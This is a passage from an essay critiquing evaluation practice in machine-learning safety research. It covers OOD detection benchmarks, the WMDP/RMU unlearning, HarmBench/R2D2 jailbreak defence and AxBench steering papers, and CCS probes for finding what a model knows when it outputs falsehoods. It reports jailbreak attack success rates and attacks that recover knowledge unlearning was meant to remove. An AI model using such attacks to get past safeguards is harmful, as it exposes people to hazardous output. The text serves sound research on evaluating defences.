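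Some of the overlap was in the labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. In other cases the known object was in the background, as in a photograph of a flying fox with oranges behind it. A strong classifier correctly recognised the oranges, and the test counted its confidence as a mistake. A weaker one mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, which the test counted as correctly detecting something unfamiliar.

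The contamination can be bad enough to make the score meaningless. In SSB-easy, a companion to SSB-hard, 53.4% of the images contained known objects. A perfect detector that ranked those images like any other familiar ones would get every comparison involving the other 46.6% right, and half of the rest, so its AUROC would be 0.466 + 0.534 × 0.5, or about 0.73. Vaze and colleagues, who created the set, had reported 0.787 for the maximum logit. Part of that score must come from flagging images that contain known objects.

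In one comparison, contaminated images in the test set made the newer method's advantage look smaller than it was. Bitterwolf and colleagues set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images and measured what share of unfamiliar ones it also accepted. With a vision transformer, removing the contaminated images from Species cut this rate by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and 33.2 for the newer method, the Mahalanobis distance.

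They then built a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 new classes, and checked every image themselves. Later papers such as *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) use it. OpenOOD also includes NINCO, but pairs it with SSB-hard in its near group for ImageNet-1K, so small differences in that column of the table above deserve little weight.

### Retraining the classifier

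Vaze and colleagues suspected that much of the published progress came from better classifiers. They studied *open-set recognition*, in which researchers train on some of a dataset's classes and test whether a detector can spot the others. Across three methods and the standard benchmarks, accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with the AUROC for detecting new ones.

So they trained the baseline classifier for longer, with more varied images and other standard improvements. On TinyImageNet, this raised MSP's AUROC from 0.577 to 0.827, above the best published result among the methods they compared, 0.793. The same training raised the AUROC of a leading method, ARPL + CS, from 0.782 to 0.825.

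The averages over their six benchmarks separate the effect of training from the effect of the score:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| MSP, as earlier papers reported it | 0.790 |
| MSP, better training | 0.928 |
| Maximum logit, better training | 0.946 |
| ARPL + CS, better training | 0.945 |

Better training accounts for nearly 90% of the baseline's improvement, and switching from MSP to the maximum logit accounts for the rest. The baseline still needed that switch to match ARPL + CS, because MSP with better training was 0.017 behind.

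Better training can widen a method's lead over the baseline. The OpenOOD team trained an ImageNet-1K classifier with AugMix, which uses blends of altered images. On the near test sets, the MSP baseline rose from 0.760 to 0.775, but ASH rose from 0.782 to 0.822, so its lead more than doubled.

### New classes and wrong answers

Papers on OOD detection often say that they aim to prevent classifier errors, but they test *new-class detection*, which means identifying images whose class was absent from training. Their stated aim calls for *failure detection*, which means identifying images the classifier gets wrong. An image of a new class is a positive in both tasks, since any answer the classifier gives is wrong. But if a classifier trained on dogs and cats mistakes a blurred dog for a cat, a perfect failure detector would flag the image, while a perfect new-class detector would accept it.

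Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tested both on the same detectors. They took 31,807 images of 637 new classes from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K comes from, so that the images would differ in content but not in style. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks. OpenImage-O, in the first results column, comes from a different source.

| Detector | New classes, OpenImage-O | New classes, ImageNet-OOD | Failures, ImageNet-OOD |
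|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.869 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Energy score | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.831 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.659 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.810 |

ASH beats maximum softmax probability (MSP) by 0.055 on OpenImage-O but has no lead on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues argue that newer detectors respond more to changes in style than to new content. As a control, they ran detectors on networks with random weights, which had not learned from any images. The detectors still scored blurred images as less familiar than ordinary ones, and noisy images as more familiar.

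MSP detected failures better than every other detector the researchers tested. The maximum logit was 0.007 ahead of MSP on new classes but 0.028 behind on failures. The researchers traced this to known images that the classifier got wrong. The two scores ranked new-class images almost identically, but the maximum logit ranked these misclassified images as more familiar, as it would with logits like (10, 10, 1), where two classes tie. Ranking them as more familiar improves the new-class detection score, but a developer trying to catch errors needs them ranked as less familiar.

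In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) ran a broader comparison on six datasets, including animal photographs from camera traps and images of tissue samples. They measured the error rate among the answers a system keeps, averaged over all possible thresholds, so a method also scores better if it makes the classifier more accurate. The table shows their results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, as percentages (lower is better).

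| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training images | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| New varieties of known classes | 7.0 | 8.6 | 15.8 |
| Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes of object | 23.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |
| House numbers | 45.6 | 45.2 | 47.0 |

MSP did best except on new classes, where the maximum logit did slightly better in both tests. Jaeger and colleagues left misclassified known images out of those two tests, so the flaw Yang and colleagues found can't explain the maximum logit's lead here. Over the whole study, MSP or a version of it came first or close to first on everything except new classes. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly found that no advanced score consistently beat softmax confidence across its medical datasets.

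Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding in ordinary software can weaken the MSP baseline. Vision transformers are often so confident that 32-bit arithmetic rounds many of their top probabilities to exactly 1, which gives those images the same MSP score. On CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. A paper that computed MSP with 32-bit numbers could therefore report a gain of 0.09 for a detector no better than 64-bit MSP.

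### Where newer detectors do better

For new classes, the most consistent gains come from detectors that use the activations before the logits. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that two kinds beat MSP with most classifiers. One uses the *relative Mahalanobis distance*, which adjusts the ordinary distance for how far an image lies from the training data as a whole. The other uses the cosine between an image's activations and a vector for each class. On ImageNet-OOD, a cosine score came first, but it beat MSP by only 0.009.

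The classifier's training probably explains much of the difference in size. Yang and colleagues used convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. The gains on NINCO were largest for models pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K, and the best result came from a transformer pretrained this way, using the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. ImageNet-21K includes some of the test classes, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found no sign that the overlap mattered much. Other kinds of large-scale pretraining helped less.

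These detectors can fail on very easy inputs. With one modern convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white and grey image as familiar, while MSP and the cosine score rejected them all. A broken camera could produce such images. The relative Mahalanobis distance failed several such tests on at least 21 of 26 models, and the cosine score on 7, so the cosine score looks safer.

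A better model can also improve detection without a new detector. The OpenOOD team put a linear classifier on DINOv2, a large model that learned from images without labels, and compared it with an ordinary classifier of the same size. With only MSP and the maximum logit as detectors, DINOv2 did better on every test. CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, did better on far test sets but not clearly on near ones. On NINCO, CLIP without further training did worse than ordinary ImageNet classifiers.

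*Outlier exposure*, which trains a model on examples of unfamiliar images, works when those examples resemble the test images. In OpenOOD, it raised the AUROC on the near sets for CIFAR-100 from 0.803 to 0.883, partly because the training examples were similar to one of the test sets. On the far sets for a 200-class version of ImageNet, it scored 0.890, below MSP's 0.901. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) likewise found that outlier exposure was the best method on standard benchmarks but did poorly at large scale, while scores that respond to activation size were more dependable.

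The most reliable improvement on MSP for failure detection is also a softmax score. Jaeger and colleagues ran a convolutional network 50 times per image, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and averaged the probabilities. This lowered the error measure on ordinary test images from all six datasets, for example from 6.2% to 5.3% on the camera-trap photographs. The technique takes many times the computation, and it made a transformer much worse on photographs from new camera locations.

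Recent papers continue to report gains on the standard benchmarks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) combines the maximum logit with some of the next-highest ones, which reduced the false positive rate on ImageNet-1K by 6.73% compared with the maximum logit alone. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) claims that its detector has a stable average across the CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks, not that it is best on every dataset, and reports that several rivals do well only on particular datasets.

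A detector that does well on average across these benchmarks may not do as well in specialised uses, because CIFAR and ImageNet classifiers train on very varied images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that both logit-based and distance-based detectors get worse when all the training images come from one domain, such as medical scans or factory inspection. A hospital would learn more by comparing a new detector with MSP on its own scans, including some from an unfamiliar machine and some showing conditions absent from the training data.

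## Publishing a new benchmark and a new method together

Many AI safety papers introduce a benchmark together with a method that does well on it. Researchers can favour one method through their choice of existing test sets, even if the experiment contains no errors. Those who build the benchmark themselves have even more freedom, because they also decide what to measure and which training data to release with it.

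Often no suitable test existed. Li and colleagues built WMDP because existing tests of hazardous knowledge were private or covered only a few narrow risks. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated jailbreaks. The limit on the number of tokens in the target model's output could alone change an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%.

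Adding a method also makes the benchmark more convincing. If every method fails a new test, readers may wonder whether the task is impossible or the test is broken. A method that succeeds helps answer both doubts and gives later researchers working code and a score to beat. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) credits HarmBench's link to adversarial training with letting researchers develop attacks and defences together. A paper with both is probably easier to publish too, but the unlearning benchmark TOFU became popular even though the methods in its original paper performed poorly.

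The pairing can favour the team's own method in several ways:

- The team can choose a metric that rewards what its method does best.
- It sees its method's results while the test is still changing, and can adjust either one.
- It picks the rival methods and decides how much effort to spend on tuning them.
- It may train its method on data from the same source as the test questions.

Publishing a benchmark and a method together matters because a few benchmarks dominate unlearning research. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that 31% of 72 unlearning papers used TOFU or WMDP, and that papers using any of the five most popular tests received over 80% of the citations. A method that comes with a popular benchmark is likely to become a standard baseline regardless of its merit.

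### WMDP and RMU

Li and colleagues first published RMU under the name CUT. That version pushed activations in a direction computed from pairs of prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". The later version uses a random direction and scores about the same, so the method's success probably didn't depend on the "novice" direction.

The team called the method state-of-the-art and compared it with three others on Zephyr 7B. Two of these, SCRUB and SSD, came from image classification. The team then ran the method on a larger model, Yi 34B, but left out the other three because they had performed poorly on Zephyr. The table gives accuracy in percent, where lower is better for WMDP and higher is better for MMLU and two of its subjects.

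| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.5 | 58.5 | 52.4 | 63.0 |
| LLMU | 59.5 | 45.2 | 40.3 | 50.0 |
| SCRUB | 43.4 | 51.9 | 41.0 | 62.0 |
| SSD | 55.2 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 55.0 |
| RMU (first version) | 29.3 | 57.0 | 22.9 | 50.0 |

RMU comes first in the first two columns. In the last two, which cover the harmless subjects closest to the removed ones, it comes last and joint last. This barely shows in the overall MMLU score because virology is only one of 57 subjects, so a fall of 30 points there lowers the average by about half a point. Some loss in virology is hard to avoid for a method that really removes knowledge of dangerous viruses, and the rivals had removed much less. The team reported the problem openly, but the headline metric still favored RMU.

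Li and colleagues did tune the rival methods, trying 36 settings each for LLMU and SSD and at least 18 for SCRUB. For their own method they tried 30 layers, five training lengths and five weights on the retention term, which is about 40 settings if they varied one thing at a time and 750 if they tried every combination. They describe no separate validation questions, so they may have chosen the settings using the test itself. SCRUB's results also show how much the choice of setting matters. Its WMDP scores are similar in the paper's main table and appendix, but its scores on a test of conversation are 7.09 and 1.43.

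The biology forget set included the papers that the team had used to write the test questions. SCRUB trained on the same data, so RMU gained no advantage over it. But using those papers makes unlearning look easier than it would be for a developer who can't collect the exact sources of the knowledge to be removed. The team also collected retain sets of ordinary biology and computing text, but used general Wikipedia text instead because RMU worked better with it. SCRUB used the same Wikipedia text, though the team hadn't chosen it to suit SCRUB.

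The team had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. The models' accuracy on these was similar to their accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so RMU had not merely fitted the public questions. The withheld questions came from the same writing process, though, so they can't show how RMU does on questions from another source.

Li and colleagues claimed more robustness for RMU than their tests supported. They reported that a GCG attack on the unlearned model failed after 2,500 steps, but they had tried only two prompts. They also found that fine-tuning could restore the knowledge RMU was meant to remove, and they recommended the method only for models whose weights stay private. Łucki and colleagues later recovered practically all of that knowledge with attacks adapted to RMU.

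RMU has since lost its lead on WMDP. Refusal training matched it on forgetting but reduced general ability more. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its new method has lower WMDP accuracy than RMU on two models, with slightly higher MMLU accuracy. The new method's inventors ran that comparison, so RMU may now be the baseline that gets less care.

Dorna and colleagues ran a better test on TOFU, giving all eight methods equal tuning. RMU came a close second on their overall score, but it scored lowest of the eight on general usefulness, at 0.61, and it falls to fifth if the overall score excludes privacy. The main argument for RMU on WMDP was that it kept the model's other abilities, and that result didn't hold on TOFU. TOFU may be a poor fit for RMU, which was designed to remove a whole subject, because the model has to forget some invented authors while remembering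 others just like them.

### HarmBench and R2D2

HarmBench has 510 harmful behaviours, of which 200 are plain requests, 100 come with supporting text, 100 ask for copyrighted material and 110 include an image. An attack generates prompts for each behaviour, the target model answers with up to 512 tokens, and a classifier judges the answers. For copyrighted material, the software checks whether the answer reproduces the original text.

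Mazeika and colleagues took more care than most to prevent tuning on the test. They set aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for the final score. They also trained two classifiers from different base models, one for developing attacks and one for the final score. Researchers had optimised several earlier attacks against the same judge that later scored them.

The second classifier gives less protection than it seems to. On about 600 answers labelled by people, the two classifiers made 51 and 41 mistakes, 26 of them on the same answers. Classifiers with independent errors would share only three or four, though the team considered the overlap small. An attack that learns to fool the development classifier would therefore often fool the final one too.

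The paper's defence, R2D2, trains a model against a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each of 500 steps, GCG improves eight of the prompts against the current model. Training then lowers the probability of the answer each prompt is meant to elicit and raises the probability of a fixed refusal. It also includes ordinary conversations to help preserve the model's other abilities. Keeping the pool from step to step saves a lot of time, because GCG takes about 20 minutes to generate one prompt from scratch.

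Mazeika and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art robustness to GCG among defences built into the model, and improved robustness to every attack they ran. The table gives attack success in percent. TAP is similar to PAIR but explores several lines of rewording at once, and AutoDAN evolves human-written jailbreaks.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | Zephyr 7B with R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
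| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

Both claims hold, but R2D2 helps most against GCG, the attack it was trained on. The benchmark's average favours R2D2 because seven of the 16 text attacks optimise a string of tokens much as GCG does. Attacks on R2D2 succeed 2.7% of the time on average for those seven and 31.4% for the other nine. The paper's text ranks R2D2 third for average robustness, behind two Llama 2 models. In the full results, a third Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, also did better, with an average attack success rate of 10.4% compared with R2D2's 18.9%.

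The baselines were chat models released by other developers, and no rival defence started from the same base model. Zephyr was a particularly easy comparison because its developers had not trained it to avoid harmful answers. R2D2 cut compliance with undisguised harmful requests from Zephyr's 83% to 1%, but ordinary refusal fine-tuning might have done nearly as well. Training Zephyr to give the same fixed refusal without GCG prompts would have shown how much those prompts added.

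The choice of baseline may also have hidden some loss of general ability. R2D2 scored 6.0 on a conversation test, which Mazeika and colleagues compared with 6.5 for a different model, Mistral 7B Instruct. Li and colleagues measured Zephyr itself at 7.33 on the same test. The two teams may have run the test differently, but Zephyr was the natural comparison, as it was for robustness.

Later tests confirmed the strength and the weakness. In Zou and colleagues' comparison with circuit breaking, R2D2 again did well against GCG, and PAIR succeeded about as often as HarmBench had reported for plain requests. Latent adversarial training then matched or beat R2D2 on nearly every measure, with far less compute. The inventors of a rival defence ran each comparison, so neither was neutral. The first comparison was also not fully independent of HarmBench, because Zou and Phan had worked on both papers.

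### AxBench and ReFT-r1

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to test two things, detecting a concept and steering towards it, and their own method trains one direction *w* to do both. For a text with activations *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ, the detection score of token *i* is max(0, *h*ᵢ·*w*). To steer, ReFT-r1 averages the *k* highest scores in the text, calls the result *m*, and changes every activation during training:

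*h*ᵢ ← *h*ᵢ + *m* *w*

Training makes the example answers more likely and penalises the scores outside the top *k*. AxBench scores the two tasks separately, but its choice of tasks still suits a method trained to do both.

The paper nevertheless reported that prompting and fine-tuning steered better than its own new method, ReFT-r1, which came fifth. LoReFT, an earlier fine-tuning method by the same lead author, came second. In detection, ReFT-r1 was statistically level with the two best methods on average, but at one layer of the larger model it did worse than counting words (0.869 against 0.912). A team that wanted a clear win could have left out prompting, as earlier steering papers often had.

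ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the next best steering method, but this comparison was less fair. ReFT-r1 was trained on examples that GPT-4o-mini had written, and the same pipeline produced the detection test, though with harder negative examples. The sparse autoencoders were not trained on such examples.

The supervised steering vector is almost an ablation of ReFT-r1, since it also learns a vector that makes the example answers more likely but leaves out the detection part. It scored far lower than ReFT-r1 at every layer. Wu and colleagues took gaps like this as a sign that learning detection and steering together may be the key to progress. But Bao and colleagues later trained a plain vector with varying strengths, and it scored slightly higher than ReFT-r1 at layer 10 of the smaller model (0.663 against 0.633). ReFT-r1's original advantage there probably came from setting a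 sensible strength during training, which doesn't require a detector.

Newer methods have scored well above ReFT-r1 on AxBench. At layer 20 of the smaller model, Heyman and Vandeputte's method scored 0.871, compared with 0.509 for ReFT-r1. Both figures come from the inventors of the methods, and they give little evidence of how the methods would perform on behaviours unlike those in AxBench.

### Telling bias from ordinary progress

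All three methods lost their lead on their own benchmarks, but this alone isn't evidence of bias. Researchers rarely publish a new method that performs worse than the old one, so almost any leading method will fall in the rankings after a few years. A better test for bias is whether the method still beats the baselines from its original paper after someone else tunes them. ReFT-r1 failed this test against the supervised vector at one layer. R2D2's original baselines were finished chat models, so there was nothing to retune.

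Three pairs are also too few to estimate how often benchmark authors' methods lose rank. A systematic study could sample many papers that introduce both a benchmark and a method, record how each new method ranked against the methods it was originally compared with, and check whether that ranking held in later tests by people who had invented none of the methods.

Dorna and colleagues show that a team can build a comparison without favouring itself. They credit four of the eight methods they ranked to earlier papers by members of their team: gradient difference, two ways of training a model to say "I don't know", and AltPO, which trains a model to give alternative answers. All four scored 0.15 or less. If the team had left privacy out of the score, its own methods would have taken the top three places. It chose a metric that included privacy, following the ranking procedure of an earlier public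 competition.

The OpenOOD team published a benchmark for out-of-distribution detection without proposing a new detector. They compared existing detectors and found that almost none consistently beat the simple softmax baseline. Researchers who needed to show that their own new detector was better would have had a reason to emphasise the tests where it did well.

### What the remedies can fix

A held-out split stops researchers from fitting their method to particular test questions. Thaker and colleagues point out that without one, anyone designing a filter for an unlearning benchmark has to look at the test questions. HarmBench has a split, but its test behaviours are public, so the rule against tuning on them depends on trust. WMDP's private questions are harder to tune on. A split can't correct a biased metric or a poor choice of baselines. R2D2's flattering average, for example, would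 have been the same on any random selection of behaviours.

The best evidence for letting others tune the baselines comes from AxBench, where a team that wanted the supervised vector to work got far better results from it. That team also had a stake in the outcome, since its own method built on the vector. Having a third party set an equal tuning budget avoids both conflicts of interest, provided the available settings suit every method.

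An open leaderboard lets inventors submit their own best versions, so no method's score depends on how much effort a rival puts into it. But it also makes it easy to enter many variants and keep the best score, as Meta's 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena showed, unless the organisers limit the number of entries and keep the final test hidden. Dorna and colleagues released more than 450 trained models along with their code, so others can score the same models with a different metric without retraining them.

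The easiest remedy is to run the new method on a benchmark that someone else built. Li and colleagues warned that testing only on WMDP could give a false sense of safety, yet Thaker and colleagues cite four later papers that tested only on it.

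## Separating the method from its compute, data and prompts

When researchers introduce a new training loss together with a new prompt, more examples or more compute, comparing only the old version with the new one doesn't show how much each change contributed to the result.

### Dividing up a gain

Suppose researchers combine a new training loss with a new prompt, and a model's score on a safety test rises from 60 to 70. Two more experiments, each with only one of the changes, complete this table:

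| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old loss | 60 | 68 |
| New loss | 61 | 70 |

The prompt alone adds 8 points and the loss alone adds 1. Together they add 10, so the remaining point comes from the combination:

70 − 68 − 61 + 60 = 1

An ablation that starts from the complete method gives slightly different figures. Removing the loss lowers the score by 2 points, and removing the prompt lowers it by 9. These add up to 11 because both include the 1 point gained only when the loss and prompt are combined. The loss therefore adds 1 or 2 points, depending on the order in which the components are added, but a paper that reported only the scores of 60 and 70 could attribute all 10 points to it.

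Each change can be present or absent, so two changes give four combinations to test, three give eight and five give 32. Researchers usually test only some of them, which limits what they can conclude.

### Contrast-consistent search

A language model can output a falsehood even when its activations contain the information needed to answer correctly. A probe trained on human labels might detect this, but people can't label answers that they are unable to check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels:

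1. Write each question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts form a *contrast pair*.
2. Record the model's activations on both texts. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the word itself matters less.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average of

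   *L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises outputs near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy these conditions. They tested CCS on ten datasets. The table gives average accuracy over five models; they left out a sixth because its training had included most of the datasets.

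| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers, balanced between the two options | 67.2% |
| Main direction of variation in the contrast pairs | 70.1% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression trained with labels | 83.7% |

The second row uses principal component analysis (PCA). It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and classifies each question by which side of zero it falls on. It uses the contrast pairs but not the new loss, and achieves 2.9 points of the 4-point gain. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, credit Emmons with pointing out that PCA is about 97–98% as effective as CCS, which suggests that CCS's performance comes mostly from the contrast pairs. Their own experiments largely supported this.

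PCA isn't a perfect ablation, though, because the variance of the difference between two scores is largest when both scores are extreme and have opposite signs, which is roughly what the CCS loss rewards. The comparison therefore shows that this particular loss adds little, but it doesn't show that consistency between the two answers is irrelevant. The step from the first row to the second also combines two changes, introducing contrast pairs and reading activations instead of outputs. Finally, about 63% of CCS's average lead over the models' own answers comes from one model, T5.

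Burns and colleagues also tried to show that CCS finds what a model knows even when the model's outputs are wrong. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The models behaved much the same when the prefix contained correctly answered questions instead. Burns and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the unfamiliar format, rather than the false answers, may have caused the drop. The result still supports the more modest claim that CCS withstood a change of prompt that hurt the model's outputs.

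### Random probes and random words

An untrained probe is a useful control for CCS. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) reports that probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because of how CCS is scored. CCS doesn't identify which side of its direction means "true", so the researchers choose whichever labelling gives the higher accuracy on the test set. No probe can then score below 50%, and a random one can score well above that by chance.

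Burns replied that CCS was still far ahead, since going from the 75% accuracy of random weights to 95% cuts errors by a factor of five. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that CCS does nothing. But a reader who compares 95% with the 50% expected by chance credits the training with 25 points that random weights achieve without it.

Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, each time forcing it to find a direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, the average accuracy had fallen only slightly. CCS had therefore found one of many directions that predict the right answer, and the method doesn't identify which of them, if any, represents what the model believes. Burns agreed and said the team had never claimed that its direction was unique.

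Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss can't distinguish truth from other yes–no properties of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. For any such property, a probe has zero loss if it outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof doesn't establish that a linear probe can express every such property, or that training would find such a probe, so they also ran experiments.

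"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" describes an experiment that added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), PCA and a clustering method all distinguished positive reviews from negative ones well before the change, but their accuracy fell to 50% after it. PCA and clustering sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights.

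Real data rarely contain anything so artificial, so Farquhar and colleagues also inserted a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They concede that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word in the proposed answer, but in either case the probes had not found the truth. The effect was weaker when the prompt only implied Alice's view. Nearly half of the CCS probes still predicted her view, but the other two methods mostly gave the right answer.

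The choice of prompt can also change the result even when the prompt contains no distraction. On questions about common misconceptions, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally made all three methods more accurate. But picking a prompt by its test accuracy is a form of supervision, because it requires labels, and CCS is meant for cases in which nobody has labels.

A method can also get unnoticed help from balanced training data. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that Burns and colleagues always trained on equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" questions, and shows that an imbalance can stop CCS from working. A developer without labels can't check whether the data is balanced.

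Schouten and Bloem (2025) later rewrote CCS as an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution, and recovered similar accuracy. This should remove the dependence on random starting weights, but the loss that CCS minimises is still not specific to truth.

### Unsupervised labels against simple prompts

More recent methods have a model label its own training data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. They report that a model fine-tuned on these labels performs as well as one fine-tuned on correct ("golden") labels.

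ICM has several components, and in January 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested simpler methods that use only some of them. They worked with *base models*, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. They measured the share of the gap between no examples and correctly labelled examples that each method closed:

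share = (method − no examples) / (golden labels − no examples)

The simplest method puts a few examples in the prompt and randomly labels half of them true and half false. These labels carry no information about the answers, but the examples show the model the task and format. *Bootstrapping* replaces the random labels with the model's own predictions, then uses those predictions as examples in another round. A consistency rule corrects contradictions, such as the model accepting two different answers to the same sum.

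| Method | Share closed by prompting | Share closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The ranges cover different datasets. When the task was to choose the better of two chatbot answers, using one example with a random label gave a score within a point of the score with correct labels. Correct labels still mattered in school mathematics, where accuracy stopped improving at about 61% with random labels but reached 68% with correct ones.

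The baselines in the original paper were weaker than necessary. Its prompts ended with a stray space, which tended to make the models predict numbers instead of words. Removing the space improved results slightly when the prompt had no examples and more when it had randomly labelled examples. On a task about the gender of bloggers, Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% accuracy with no examples, compared with about 65% in the original paper. With correct labels, they measured 78%, compared with 80% in the original. An unsupervised method could therefore close a gap of about 3 points in their experiment, compared with about 15 in the original. They don't know the full cause of the difference but suspect that the prompt format contributed.

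One dataset, made up of questions about common misconceptions, also leaked answers to both ICM and the simple methods. The consistency rule grouped answers by their correct labels, so if a model recognised one false answer to a question, the rule could label the other false answers correctly too.

It is still unclear how much ICM's most distinctive component, the search for mutually predictable labels, contributes. Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the method, so they used the ICM scores from the original paper, which were obtained with the stray space. In one attempt to reproduce it, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%. The ablation shows that simple methods reach nearly the same ceiling on these tasks, but it does not show that the search is useless.

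The amount of data matters too. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by roughly 10 points, but the simple methods mostly did not improve or fell to near chance. Nobody tested ICM at this size. Fine-tuning on a small training set probably draws out abilities the model already has, while on a large one the model also learns something new, so matching the results of correct labels with 2,000 examples is easier than it sounds.

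*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested prompting and probing methods under harder conditions. All of them performed worse when the data contained a feature more prominent than truth, as the banana experiment would suggest. Some also performed worse on imbalanced data, and the methods were often overconfident on questions about values, which may have no correct answer. Combining several predictors helped with some of the distracting features but did not solve the problem.

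### Debate, voting and the number of answers

In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Three copies answering in three rounds produce nine answers. Comparing the debate's final answer with a single answer mixes the effect of the discussion with the effect of having nine answers. The right baseline is a majority vote over nine separately sampled answers.

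Suppose that a model is right 60% of the time on a question with two options, and that its answers are independent. A vote over three answers is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

and the same calculation for nine answers gives 0.733. If a debate with nine answers scored 73%, it would appear to lead by 13 points over a single answer and by 8 over a vote of three. Over a vote of nine, it would have no lead at all.

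| Baseline | Accuracy | Apparent gain from a debate that scores 73% |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60% | 13 points |
| Vote over three | 65% | 8 points |
| Vote over nine | 73% | none |

Researchers have to run the majority vote instead of calculating its accuracy from that of a single answer, because repeated answers from one model aren't independent. If the model is wrong 70% of the time on some question, voting makes it wrong more often. Debate could do better on such questions, since a good argument might persuade the majority to change its answer. Debate also uses more computation per answer, because each debater has to read the other answers before it writes, so a vote with the same computation as a nine-answer debate would get more than nine answers.

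Voting deserves this care because it is a strong baseline, as it was against the scaffolds that Gideoni and colleagues tested.

Comparing methods at equal compute would matter for ICM as well. ICM has to run the model on every example labelled so far to decide on each new label, so its total compute grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four H200 chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes. ICM used more compute than the simple methods, yet they still nearly matched it.

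### Anthropic's automated researchers

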